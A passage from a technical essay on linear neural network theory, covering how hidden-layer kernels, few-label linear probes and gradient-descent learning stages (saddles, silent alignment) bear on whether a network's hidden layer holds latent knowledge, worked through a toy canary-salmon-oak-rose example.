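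*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that all networks with this property have the same hidden kernel, whatever their individual weights. With one-hot inputs, this kernel is the matrix square root of the output kernel, the table of inner products between the items' outputs. Each mode adds s times the product of the two items' entries in its pattern v to the hidden kernel, and s² times that product to the output kernel. The canary's hidden-kernel entry with itself is 1.59, the sum of √7/4 = 0.66 from the all-items mode, √3/4 = 0.43 from the animal-plant mode and 0.50 from the canary-salmon mode. For the canary and the salmon, the canary-salmon contribution is negative, so the entry is 0.59. For the canary and the oak, that contribution is zero and the animal-plant contribution is negative, so the entry is 0.23.

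Now give a probe two labels, +1 for the canary and −1 for the oak, and ask it about the salmon. Many probes fit both labels exactly. The minimum-norm probe is the one with the smallest weights, which is also where ridge regression ends up as λ shrinks to zero. It must be a multiple of h_canary − h_oak, since any other component would add length without helping to fit the labels. Choosing the multiple that gives the canary a score of 1, the salmon's score is

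(0.594 − 0.228) / (1.594 − 0.228) ≈ 0.27

and the rose gets −0.27 by symmetry. The same calculation works for a probe on the raw inputs or on the network's seven outputs:

| Where the probe reads | Inner product, same item | Same kingdom | Different kingdoms | Salmon's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden layer | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Outputs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

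A probe trained on the raw input with two labeled examples, the canary as an animal and the oak as a plant, has no basis for classifying the salmon. A probe trained on the hidden layer with the same two examples groups the salmon with the canary and the rose with the oak. With two labels, only the hidden layer passes the access test for "animal", even though every probe on the hidden layer is equivalent to a probe on the input, and vice versa.

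The penalty shows where the 0.27 comes from. A probe that fits both labels and scores the salmon s and the rose −s is a mixture of the animal-plant pattern, with weight (1 + s)/2, and the two within-pair contrasts, each with weight (1 − s)/2. Its penalty is proportional to

(1 + s)²/μ + (1 − s)²

where μ is the kernel's stretch along the animal-plant pattern divided by its stretch along the within-pair contrasts. The cheapest choice is s = (μ − 1)/(μ + 1). For the raw input μ is 1, for the hidden layer it is √3, and for the outputs it is 3, which gives the three scores in the table. A researcher who whitened the hidden activations first, rescaling them so that every direction had the same spread across the four items, would set μ back to 1 and lose the effect entirely.

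Saxe and colleagues had used the one-label version of this calculation to model how children extend a new fact from one thing to another. In their model, the network learns a new property of a familiar item by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output. The property then spreads to a second item in proportion to the inner product of the two items' hidden activities, divided by the inner product of the first item's activity with itself. If the minimum-norm network learns a new property of canaries, it predicts the same property for salmon with strength 0.37, and for oaks and roses with strength 0.14. If the new output were trained on the raw inputs instead, the property would not spread at all.

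The same bias makes other properties harder to learn. Suppose the property is "canary or oak", and the labels are +1 for the canary and −1 for the rose. The hidden-layer probe again gives the salmon 0.27, and it gives the oak −0.27, so both signs are wrong. Training reduces the penalty for the full "animal" labeling from 4 on the input to 2.31 on the hidden layer, but the penalty for the full "canary or oak" labeling is 4 on both.

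An untrained layer gives no such advantage on average. Roberts and Yaida show that suitably scaled random weights preserve the inner products of the inputs on average, even through many layers, so the average kernel is the one in the raw-input row. But they also show that individual networks vary around that average, with more variation in deeper networks and less in wider ones. For a single layer of seven units with normally distributed random weights, the salmon's score has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and roughly one such layer in three would score the salmon above 0.27 by chance. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes about 200 units, so a few-label probe of a small network needs many untrained controls.

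The last row of the table weakens the case for calling this latent knowledge. With the same two labels, a probe on the outputs gives the salmon 0.50, nearly twice the hidden layer's score. The second matrix stretches the animal-plant pattern again, so the grouping is only half developed in the hidden layer. The hidden layer's guess would be closer for a property that the salmon shared only weakly with the canary, say at strength 0.2, but "animal" is not such a property. A one-matrix regression trained on the same table has the same seven outputs and would also score 0.50, so the advantage over the raw input comes from training on the table and doesn't require depth. If the questioner can see all seven outputs, "animal" also fails the unreported test, because the outputs show the grouping more strongly than the hidden layer does.

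## How far the function fixes the hidden layer

The salmon's score of 0.27 came from one particular network, the one with the smallest weights. Other networks give exactly the same outputs and different scores. To build one, take any invertible matrix Q with as many rows and columns as there are hidden units, and replace W₁ and W₂ with

QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activity from h to Qh but leaves every output the same, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. The weights are therefore non-identifiable, meaning that inputs and outputs alone cannot determine them. If Q is a rotation, the hidden kernel stays the same, but most invertible matrices stretch some directions more than others, which changes which inputs have similar hidden activity. A grouping in the hidden layer might therefore depend only on which of these networks training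 happened to reach.

In an extreme example from the table of living things, two columns of W₁ in the minimum-weight-norm network are exchanged, so that the salmon gets the oak's hidden activity and the oak gets the salmon's. The four activities are still linearly independent, so a new second matrix can map them to the correct properties, leaving all 28 outputs correct. But the canary's hidden activity now has an inner product of 0.59 with the oak's and 0.23 with the salmon's. A minimum-norm probe trained on two labels, +1 for the canary and −1 for the rose, now gives the salmon −0.27 instead of +0.27 and so classifies it as a plant. The swap increases the sum of squared weights only slightly, from 12.8 to about 13.6, which is still below the names network's 16.

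The outputs constrain the hidden layer enough that a linear probe with enough labels must find "animal" in every network that reproduces the table, because the outputs separate animals from plants and are weighted sums of the hidden units. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a related result that covers nonlinear models. Under certain nondegeneracy assumptions, the final-layer activations of two models with the same behavior differ only by an invertible affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift. Such a map preserves what a linear probe can decode with plenty of labels, but it can change what the probe predicts when trained on only two labels.

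### Inputs the task does not need

Multiplying by Q does not produce every solution when some of the input is useless for the task. Braun and colleagues describe every solution for two-matrix networks, with any training data and any hidden layer wide enough not to be a bottleneck. They divide input patterns into relevant patterns, irrelevant patterns that vary in the training data but do not affect the best outputs, and unobserved patterns that never occur in the training data.

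All three appear if we cut the table down to growing, moving and having roots, and add a fifth input for a pine that never appears in training. The all-items and animal-plant patterns are relevant. The canary-salmon and oak-rose contrasts are irrelevant, because the two animals now have identical properties and so do the two plants. The pine's input is unobserved.

Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the smallest end-to-end map that fits the data, keeping only its r nonzero modes. Every solution then has the form

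W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

Q now has r columns, which can be any linearly independent vectors, and Q⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The first term in each line is the part that performs the task. Pᵢ and Pᵤ select the irrelevant and unobserved parts of the input, and Γ₁ and Γ₂, which are almost arbitrary, map those parts into the hidden layer. H contains the hidden activities of the training items, so the Γ₃ term depends only on hidden directions that no training item activates.

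The term Ψ cancels irrelevant input that has leaked into the directions doing the task. Three hidden units are enough to show how:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The output for moving is unit 1 minus half of unit 3, which is 1 for both animals and 0 for both plants. The output for roots is unit 2, and the output for growing is the sum of the outputs for moving and roots. Unit 1 contains a difference between canary and salmon that the task doesn't need, and W₂ can subtract it because unit 3 contains the same difference. For this subtraction to be possible, Γ₁ must place at least as many irrelevant dimensions outside the task directions as inside them.

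A probe separates the canary from the salmon perfectly in this layer, although the distinction contributes nothing to any output. Setting unit 3 to zero raises the canary's "moving" output to 1.5 and lowers the salmon's to 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the network uses the distinction. A change in the input along the canary-salmon contrast would add some amount to unit 3 and half that amount to unit 1. Making both additions directly leaves every output the same, because unit 3 only cancels the effect of the distinction in unit 1.

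### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues identify three subclasses of the general class, each defined by a quantity that its members minimize while still fitting the data.

| Class | Quantity minimized | Weights | What remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | As above | Q, Γ₁, Γ₂, Γ₃, with one condition on Γ₁ |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | As above, with a further cancelling term Φ in W₂ and a narrower Γ₃ term | The same matrices, with a further condition on unobserved inputs |
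| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | W₁ = R√N OᵀX⁺ + Γ₂Pᵤ and W₂ = E√N Rᵀ | Rotation or reflection R, and Γ₂ |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ | R only |

X is the matrix of training inputs, and ENOᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the network's outputs on them. In the cut-down example, a general solution can give the pine any properties. A least-squares solution sets all of them to zero, with Φ cancelling what the pine's input adds to the directions that training items occupy. This restriction affects only inputs outside the training data, so both classes of solution allow the same hidden layers for the four training items.

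The two minimum-norm classes remove the irrelevant input. Their hidden activity can still rotate, but the hidden kernel is unique. It is ONOᵀ for the minimum-representation-norm class and XᵀVSVᵀX for the minimum-weight-norm class. The first depends only on how similar the outputs are, while the second also depends on how similar the inputs are. The two kernels are equal when the inputs are one-hot. Braun and colleagues call a kernel task-specific if the training data determine it completely, and task-agnostic if it depends on the choice of W₁.

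Braun and colleagues show how much the task-agnostic classes allow with a network that places 16 items in a hierarchy of living things and objects. The network has 16 hidden units, so its hidden activities for the 16 items form a 16-by-16 grid. They fitted W₁ to make this grid a picture of an elephant, then trained both matrices until the outputs were right again. The resulting network solves the task, and its hidden activities still look like an elephant. The kernel is highly structured, but none of its structure corresponds to the hierarchy.

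### Comparing networks by their hidden layers

This freedom is a problem for researchers who compare hidden layers to learn whether two systems compute the same thing. One common method, linear predictivity, tests how well a regression on one system's activity predicts the other's. Braun and colleagues applied it to small networks with six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, trained on four examples, while the weights varied at random within each set of solutions. Predictions were only slightly better between networks with the same function than between networks with different ones. The class of solution mattered more, and between networks with different functions, least-squares layers predicted best and minimum-weight-norm layers worst.

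Four examples are very few, and Braun and colleagues caution that exact results depend on the task, but the reason for the pattern is more general. A least-squares layer carries both relevant and irrelevant input, so its activities usually span more dimensions than those of a minimum-norm layer, which span at most two when the network has two outputs. A regression can fit more with the extra dimensions. High predictivity may therefore show only that the first network has kept a lot of information about its input.

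Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by correlating their tables of similarities. When either network was task-agnostic, the correlation rose and fell unpredictably during the walk, even between networks with identical functions. Between task-specific networks it was constant, but a minimum-representation-norm network and a minimum-weight-norm network with the same function were still not perfectly correlated. Networks with different functions can also correlate perfectly, because changing W₂ alone changes the function without changing the hidden layer.

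A fixed probe is even more fragile. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the hidden layer at the start of a walk, and its error grew quickly as the weights moved, although the network's outputs never changed. Rotating the hidden layer is enough to cause this. Even in the minimum-weight-norm class, where the kernel is unique, a probe trained on one network will generally fail on another unless their hidden layers are aligned first. Neuroscientists have recorded similar drift in animals whose behavior was stable, and Braun and colleagues suggest that this drift need not reflect a change in what the brain computes.

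### What noise can and cannot rule out

Perhaps a good network needs a sensible hidden layer for some other reason, such as generalizing well or tolerating noise. Generalization doesn't supply one. Error on new data depends only on the end-to-end map, so all the ways of dividing the same map between W₁ and W₂ generalize equally well. The same is true of input noise. If independent noise with variance σ² disturbs every input, the expected loss is

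(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + constant

Least-squares solutions minimize this, and they include the elephant.

Noise in the weights is different. An error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activities are large, and an error in W₁ does more damage when the weights in W₂ are large. With noise scaled to the size of the inputs and the number of outputs, Braun and colleagues find an expected loss over P examples of

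(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant) / 2P

Only minimum-representation-norm solutions minimize it, so robustness to this kind of noise requires a task-specific kernel. For the table of living things, the network that pairs the canary with the oak has a sum of the two squared terms only about 7% above the minimum, so the pressure against its misleading grouping is weak.

### The same freedom in ReLU networks

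Braun and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained the network from small weights to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and its hidden layer grouped images by digit. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activities for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image.

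That requirement is weaker than keeping every output the same, since the network's scores can change as long as the same digit still scores highest. But Braun and colleagues also produced task-agnostic kernels with changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding hidden units with no outgoing weights or scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down. As in the linear theory, these changes didn't affect robustness to input noise, but they made test error rise faster when noise disturbed the weights.

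A follow-up paper, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026), shows that a broad class of such changes affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing one of these operations. In networks that compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, the paper reports hidden kernels that were nearly uncorrelated even though the functions were identical. The hidden layer can vary more when there are more spare units. It can still vary less than in a linear network, where Q can mix all the hidden units together, because a ReLU network's function requires some features that every change of this kind must preserve.

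### Which solution training reaches

Training doesn't pick a solution at random, so it may avoid those with contrived hidden representations. The simplest case is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. If the penalty is very small, training that reaches the minimum of the penalized loss ends close to a solution with the smallest weight norm. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, prove a version of this for linear networks trained to reproduce their inputs. The penalty narrows the choices of Q that give an equally good network from all invertible matrices to only rotations and reflections.

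Without weight decay, the outcome depends on where training starts. Write E for the remaining error, M − W₂W₁. The gradient-flow equations then imply that W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ change at the same rate:

W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ + W₁EᵀW₂

The difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ therefore stays constant throughout training. If each layer has a single weight and the target for their product is 6, the difference is w₂² − w₁². When both weights start at 1, the difference is 0 and both finish at about 2.45. When w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at about 2.24, the difference is 5, and w₁ finishes at 2 and w₂ at 3.

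Weights are balanced when this difference is zero. A balanced network that has learned the table must satisfy

(W₁ᵀW₁)² = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = MᵀM

so its hidden kernel, W₁ᵀW₁, is the same as in the minimum-weight-norm network. Gradient flow from a balanced start can't reach the network that pairs the canary with the oak, nor the names or answers network.

Small random weights work because they are nearly balanced. If every weight starts at around 0.01, the imbalance is more than a thousand times smaller than the squared strengths the weights must reach. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé et al., 2022) proves that balanced starting weights of any size lead to the task-specific kernel, given whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance) and some conditions on rank and the starting weights. In the paper's simulations, networks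 with large balanced starting weights learned quickly and those with small random ones learned slowly, in steps, but both ended with the same kernel. Networks with large random starting weights, which are not balanced, also learned quickly and reached the same function, but their final kernel did not reflect the task.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve a range of cases in between, where W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI. A positive λ means that the second matrix is larger, and a negative λ that the first is. After training, a mode of strength s has strength √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 in the hidden kernel. For a network with four hidden units that has learned the full table, this formula gives the salmon's score when a probe has only two labels, +1 for the canary and −1 for the oak:

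| λ | Salmon's score |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.49 |

All five networks have the same outputs, but their hidden layers range from hardly more informative about the salmon than the raw input to almost as informative as the outputs. When Dominé and colleagues taught trained networks a new feature of a single item, the feature likewise generalized better to other items as λ increased. If the first matrix is large enough, it can do its part of the task almost unchanged, so the second does the learning. If both matrices start large and random, the hidden layer roughly keeps its initial similarities, and a probe with two labels does about as well as on an untrained network.

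Real training also takes finite steps on random batches of data, which breaks the conservation law. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, model the effect as a small extra penalty on the squared gradients of individual examples. They prove that the solutions this penalty selects have hidden layers with the same kernel up to overall scale, whatever the network's width and depth. The result holds even if two networks receive differently transformed versions of the inputs. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this result, in which every layer of one deep linear network matched every layer of another after the two had trained separately on differently transformed MNIST images.

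Weight decay and batch noise don't generally lead to the same kernel. Ziyin and Chuang show that under weight decay the hidden layers still depend on how the inputs were transformed. Their own mechanism, batch noise, needs noise in the target outputs. A network that fits the table of living things exactly has zero gradient on every item, so the penalty from batch noise is zero for all solutions, and the starting balance determines which one the network reaches.

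Batch noise can even undo a balance that training has already reached. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies linear networks trained to reproduce their input through a hidden layer too narrow to do so perfectly. Once such a network has found the best possible function, the noise affects only the second matrix's gradient, and every step pushes the imbalance in the same direction. The second matrix grows and the first shrinks, at different rates for different patterns, so the hidden kernel changes while the function stays the same. The drift stops only when the weights are so large that training is about to become unstable. This systematic push disappears when the hidden layer is wide enough for perfect reconstruction, so the result matters less for overparameterized networks that fit their data exactly.

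So the reply holds for plain gradient descent with small steps, run to convergence from small or balanced weights, and for training with weight decay. In these cases, training fixes the grouping of canary with salmon, but not the roles of individual hidden units. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, behaves differently. In a two-matrix linear network with one-hot inputs, a researcher can check the kernel without relying on the training history by computing W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ from the finished weights. If the result is close to zero, the kernel is the one that the task determines.

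## What gradient descent puts in the hidden layer, and when

Two-matrix networks that start from small or balanced weights all finish with the same hidden kernel. During training they pass through other kernels, and their outputs are wrong for much of that time. Partway through training, the hidden layer might therefore contain information that the outputs don't yet show. The table of living things is a good test case because, with small starting weights, a formula describes the whole course of training.

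### One equation for each mode

Saxe and colleagues untangle the coupled gradient-flow equations for W₁ and W₂ by writing the weights in terms of the modes of the data:

W₁ = RCVᵀ and W₂ = UDRᵀ

The columns of V and U are the patterns over items and over properties, R is any rotation of the hidden units, and C and D record how strongly each matrix carries each mode. If C and D start out diagonal, so that every mode has a hidden direction to itself, they stay diagonal. The equations then split into a separate pair for each mode:

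τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Here s is the strength of the mode in the data, c and d are its strengths in W₁ and W₂, and τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The product a = cd is the mode's strength in the end-to-end map. If c and d start equal they remain equal, and the product rule gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

So a mode grows in proportion to how much of it is already there and how much is still missing. Starting from strength a₀, the solution is

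a(t) = s exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, climbs steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Small random weights are only roughly balanced, and their C and D are not diagonal. Saxe and colleagues argue that the off-diagonal terms decay during training. They checked the formula by simulating a network with 16 hidden units that learned the same four items and seven properties from small random weights. Its mode strengths followed the predicted curves closely.

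A network with one matrix obeys τ db/dt = s − b for each mode. From a start at zero, every mode covers half the distance to its final strength in τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, however strong or weak it is. With a₀ = 0.001 for the two-matrix network, the comparison comes out like this:

| Mode | Strength | Half learned, two matrices | Half learned, one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 2.65 | 1.49τ | 0.69τ |
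| Animal against plant | 1.73 | 2.15τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary against salmon; oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |

The two-matrix network first learns what living things have in common, then the difference between the kingdoms, then the differences within each kingdom. The one-matrix network learns all of this at once. At every moment, its map is the finished table with every entry scaled down by the same factor.

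Smaller starting weights make the stages sharper. The all-items mode takes 0.83τ to climb from 10% to 90% of its strength, whatever a₀ is. The wait before the climb grows as a₀ shrinks, from 1.07τ when a₀ is a thousandth to about 5τ when a₀ is a trillionth.

### A salmon that can fly

Learning in stages produces errors that a one-matrix network never makes. When the network has learned only the all-items and animal-plant modes, each contributes 0.25 to its output for whether a salmon can fly, so the output is 0.5. The canary-salmon mode then contributes −0.5, which corrects the output to zero.

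That output started near zero, which was correct, so training temporarily makes it worse. This can happen because gradient descent reduces the total error, which still falls as the network learns the animal-plant mode.

With a₀ = 0.001 the stages overlap, so the salmon's output for flying peaks at about 0.38 instead of reaching 0.5. The peak comes at 2.6τ, and the output then declines. With a₀ = 0.000001 the peak is 0.48. In the one-matrix network the three contributions grow in step and always cancel, so the output stays at zero.

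Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary errors to false beliefs that children hold for a while without having seen any evidence for them, such as the belief that worms have bones. The question for latent knowledge is whether the network holds the correct fact internally while it gives the wrong answer. At 2.6τ the canary-salmon mode has reached only 0.15 of its final strength of 1, and all of that 0.15 appears in the outputs as the difference between the canary's score for flying (0.53) and the salmon's (0.38).

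### From saddle to saddle

Geometry explains the flat stretches between stages. Suppose the end-to-end map contains only the all-items mode, at full strength. The remaining error E consists of the other three modes, whose property patterns are all at right angles to the only pattern W₂ can produce, so W₂ᵀE = 0. Similarly, EW₁ᵀ = 0 because the input patterns of those modes are at right angles to the only one W₁ responds to. These two products are the rates of change of W₁ and W₂, so no weight would change, although the total squared error is 5.

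A point like this is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The point where all weights are zero is also a saddle. In the running example, training from very small weights passes close to saddles with errors of 12, 5 and 2, and then reaches 0. The error does not level off at 1, because the canary-salmon and oak-rose modes have equal strength and grow together.

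The sigmoids describe every stage, but only when the initial weights already line up with the modes. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, drop that requirement. They draw all the weights from a normal distribution, multiply them by a factor α, and study the path gradient flow takes as α shrinks to zero. They prove that the path leaves the saddle at the origin as a network with one hidden unit per layer would, and comes arbitrarily close to a saddle where every matrix has rank one. The proof requires the strongest mode to be unique. The result holds with probability 1 for two or three matrices and at least one half for more, because they couldn't rule out the path getting stuck near the origin in those deeper networks.

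Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the path then continues to a saddle of higher rank, then another, until it reaches a minimum, as if the algorithm were training a network one unit wide, then two units wide, and so on. Their simulations show this pattern, but a random start guarantees only that the path leaves the origin in a typical direction. It might reach the next saddle along an atypical direction, from which it can't escape in the expected way. With more than two matrices, the loss also curves differently around the later saddles than around the origin, so the proof for the origin does not apply to them.

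Depth also affects how long the first escape takes. The time is proportional to ln(1/α) with two matrices and to 1/α with three. Dividing α by ten therefore adds a constant to the escape time with two matrices, but multiplies it by ten with three.

The whole sequence has been proved for one restricted family, diagonal networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) derives which saddles a two-layer diagonal network visits and when it jumps between them. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues) extends the analysis to deeper ones. But each hidden unit in these networks receives only one input, so the hidden layer cannot group the canary with the salmon.

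### Where the plateaus come from

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that plateaus in the loss can arise from the data or from the random initial weights, and that the two kinds affect the hidden layer differently.

In a fully connected linear network, the weights near a saddle grow exponentially along each mode, at a rate set by the mode's strength. All the hidden units align with the strongest unlearned mode together, and the rank of the weights increases one step at a time. In networks whose hidden units depend on the square of their own weights, such as a simplified form of the attention layers in language models, one unit outgrows the others instead. In a toy version, dv/dt = v², large values grow disproportionately fast. If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the smaller has reached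 only 0.0099 by the time the larger reaches 1. One unit learns while the rest stay near zero, which makes the weights sparse.

Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction by changing the data and the width. When they made all the strengths equal, the linear network lost every plateau except the one at the start, but the attention model kept its plateaus. Adding hidden units hardly affected the linear network but shortened the attention model's plateaus, because the largest starting values lie closer together when more units are drawn at random.

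In a linear network that starts with small random weights, the data determine the order in which the hidden layer learns distinctions. If the network were retrained from different small random weights, it would again separate kingdoms before species. This consistency is evidence that a grouping meets the requirement of having come from training rather than chance.

Training on random batches adds noise to the gradient, which could in principle scramble this order. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that it doesn't. Under the usual assumptions of balanced and aligned weights, they derive an equation for each mode separately, with a noise term whose variance for two matrices and error-free labels is proportional to

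a²(s − a)²

The noise along a mode is largest when a = s/2, before the network has finished learning it, and vanishes once a = s. With four matrices, the peak comes later, at a = 3s/5. Label errors cause the noise to persist after learning, and if they are large enough compared with s, the peak disappears. In experiments, the network still learned the modes in order of strength, though more slowly than under plain gradient descent. The noise peaked before each mode was fully learned, even when the weights were not perfectly balanced or aligned.

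A researcher who already knows the modes could therefore use gradient noise to see which one the network is learning. The noise is little help in detecting modes before they start to grow. For a mode of strength 1, the noise variance at a = 0.001 is more than 60,000 times smaller than at the peak.

### What the network knows on a plateau

According to the formula, a network on a plateau has not yet learned the next distinction. Most of what it will later learn is absent from both the hidden layer and the outputs.

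"Absent" needs a qualification, because unlearned modes grow while stronger ones are being learned. When the all-items mode is half learned, the animal-plant mode has grown from 0.001 to 0.16, and the canary-salmon mode to 0.02. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the weights start at size ε, then by the time those for the strongest mode reach ordinary size, the others have grown to about ε raised to the power 1 − s₂/s₁, where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. For the living things, that power is 0.35. Weights for the animal-plant mode that started at a millionth would have grown to nearly a hundredth, which is small but thousands of times their starting size.

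During training, each mode is also closer to its final strength in the hidden layer than in the outputs. A mode with strength a in the end-to-end map has strength √a in each matrix, so a mode at a fraction f of its final strength in the map is at the larger fraction √f in each matrix. When the all-items mode is half learned, for example, the animal-plant mode has 9% of its final strength in the end-to-end map but 30% in W₁.

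To see whether this head start amounts to anything, take the two-label probe again, with +1 for the canary and −1 for the oak. Writing a₂ for the current strength of the animal-plant mode and a₃ for that of the within-pair contrasts, a minimum-norm probe on the hidden layer gives the salmon

(a₂ − a₃) / (a₂ + a₃)

and a probe on the seven outputs gives it the same expression with a₂² and a₃² in place of a₂ and a₃.

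| Time | Squared error left | Salmon's score from the hidden layer | Salmon's score from the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5τ | 11.90 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| τ | 10.92 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 2.1τ | 2.66 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 3.45τ | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| End of training | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The grouping of salmon with canary is strongest in the middle of training, at about 2.1τ, and much weaker in the finished network. At that point the layer has learned that both are animals and has barely begun to tell them apart, which is also why the salmon seems able to fly. Someone hunting for a good "animal" probe with very few labels would do better with this half-trained checkpoint than with the final weights. (Studies of children find something similar: their generalizations often become more specific with age.)

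At 0.5τ the error has fallen by less than 1%, yet the hidden layer already groups the salmon with the canary more strongly than the fully trained network does. This looks much more like latent knowledge than anything on the later plateaus does.

### Alignment before the loss falls

The table assumes that each hidden direction already belongs to one mode when training starts. Random initial weights point in all directions, so they must first align with the modes. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, find that this alignment happens early, while the outputs are still close to zero, and call it silent alignment.

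They measure it with the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which records how much a small training step on one input would change the output for another. It differs from the hidden kernel, but in a two-matrix linear network with a single output the two are closely related:

K(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′) + |w₂|² x·x′

Here w₂ is the list of weights from the hidden units to the output. The first term is the hidden kernel, and the second is the similarity of the raw inputs, scaled by the size of w₂.

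Let the correct output be sβ·x, where β is a direction of length one in the input space. Suppose also that the inputs are whitened. At the start the network's output is so small that the error is practically the whole target, and the gradient-flow equations reduce to

dw₂/dt = sW₁β

dW₁/dt = sw₂βᵀ

Growth along β in each layer now speeds up growth in the other, so both grow exponentially. The parts of W₁ at right angles to β stay at their starting size. The β direction begins to dominate after a time of about 1/s, however small the starting weights were. The loss begins to fall only after a time proportional to ln(s/σ²)/s, where σ sets the scale of the starting weights. Shrinking σ therefore lengthens the gap between these two times without limit. From the time the loss begins to fall, the NTK keeps its shape and only grows. As a result, the final network gives the same answers as a kernel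 regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples, with the final NTK as the measure of similarity.

The condition is harder to meet with several outputs, because every mode has to finish aligning before the strongest one is learned. The running example barely meets it. The weakest modes take about τ to align, and with a₀ = 0.001 the strongest mode, the all-items mode, is half learned at 1.49τ. Lowering a₀ to 0.000001 delays that only to 2.79τ.

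Atanasov and colleagues also looked for the effect in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 whitened images. The NTK aligned with the labels by about time 50, but the loss did not start to change until about time 300. The trained network's answers on new images closely matched a regression with the final NTK, while a regression with the initial NTK did poorly. A larger image classifier, a Wide-ResNet trained on 100 whitened photographs, behaved similarly. In linear networks with three or more matrices, as σ shrinks, the times for alignment and for learning grow at the same rate. Theory alone therefore doesn't guarantee a gap, but alignment still came first in simulations.

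The early alignment depends heavily on whitening. When the inputs are correlated or unequally common, the weights first turn toward Σβ, where Σ is the matrix of input correlations, and only later toward β. Suppose the canary appears in training three times as often as each of the other items, and the target is the "animal" score, (1, 1, −1, −1). The early direction is then (3, 1, −1, −1), which gives the canary three times the salmon's weight. The hidden layer has to correct this while the loss is falling, so the alignment is neither complete nor silent. Atanasov and colleagues tested this on photographs whitened to different degrees and found that with less whitening, the NTK kept changing for longer and predicted the final network less well.

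A later paper suggests that the effect is nonetheless common in strongly feature-learning networks. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided the outputs of various image models by a constant γ, which forces the internal features to change more before the outputs can fit the data. With large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. The kernel aligned with the task during the flat period.

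Depth strengthens the final alignment. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, score alignment from 0 to 1 by how closely the NTK matches a kernel built only from the correct answers. For a linear network trained from small weights, they find that the target's contribution to the NTK grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers. With four one-hot inputs and one target, their formula gives an alignment of 0.50 for no hidden layers, 0.76 for one and 0.92 for three. In ReLU networks with ten outputs, the part of the NTK belonging to each output aligned best with that output's own target, but linear networks showed no such specialization.

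### Turning up the outputs

During silent alignment, training puts the right direction in the hidden layer, but the loss barely reflects it. The outputs are tiny, but they may still reveal the direction to someone who can read them exactly and multiply them by a million.

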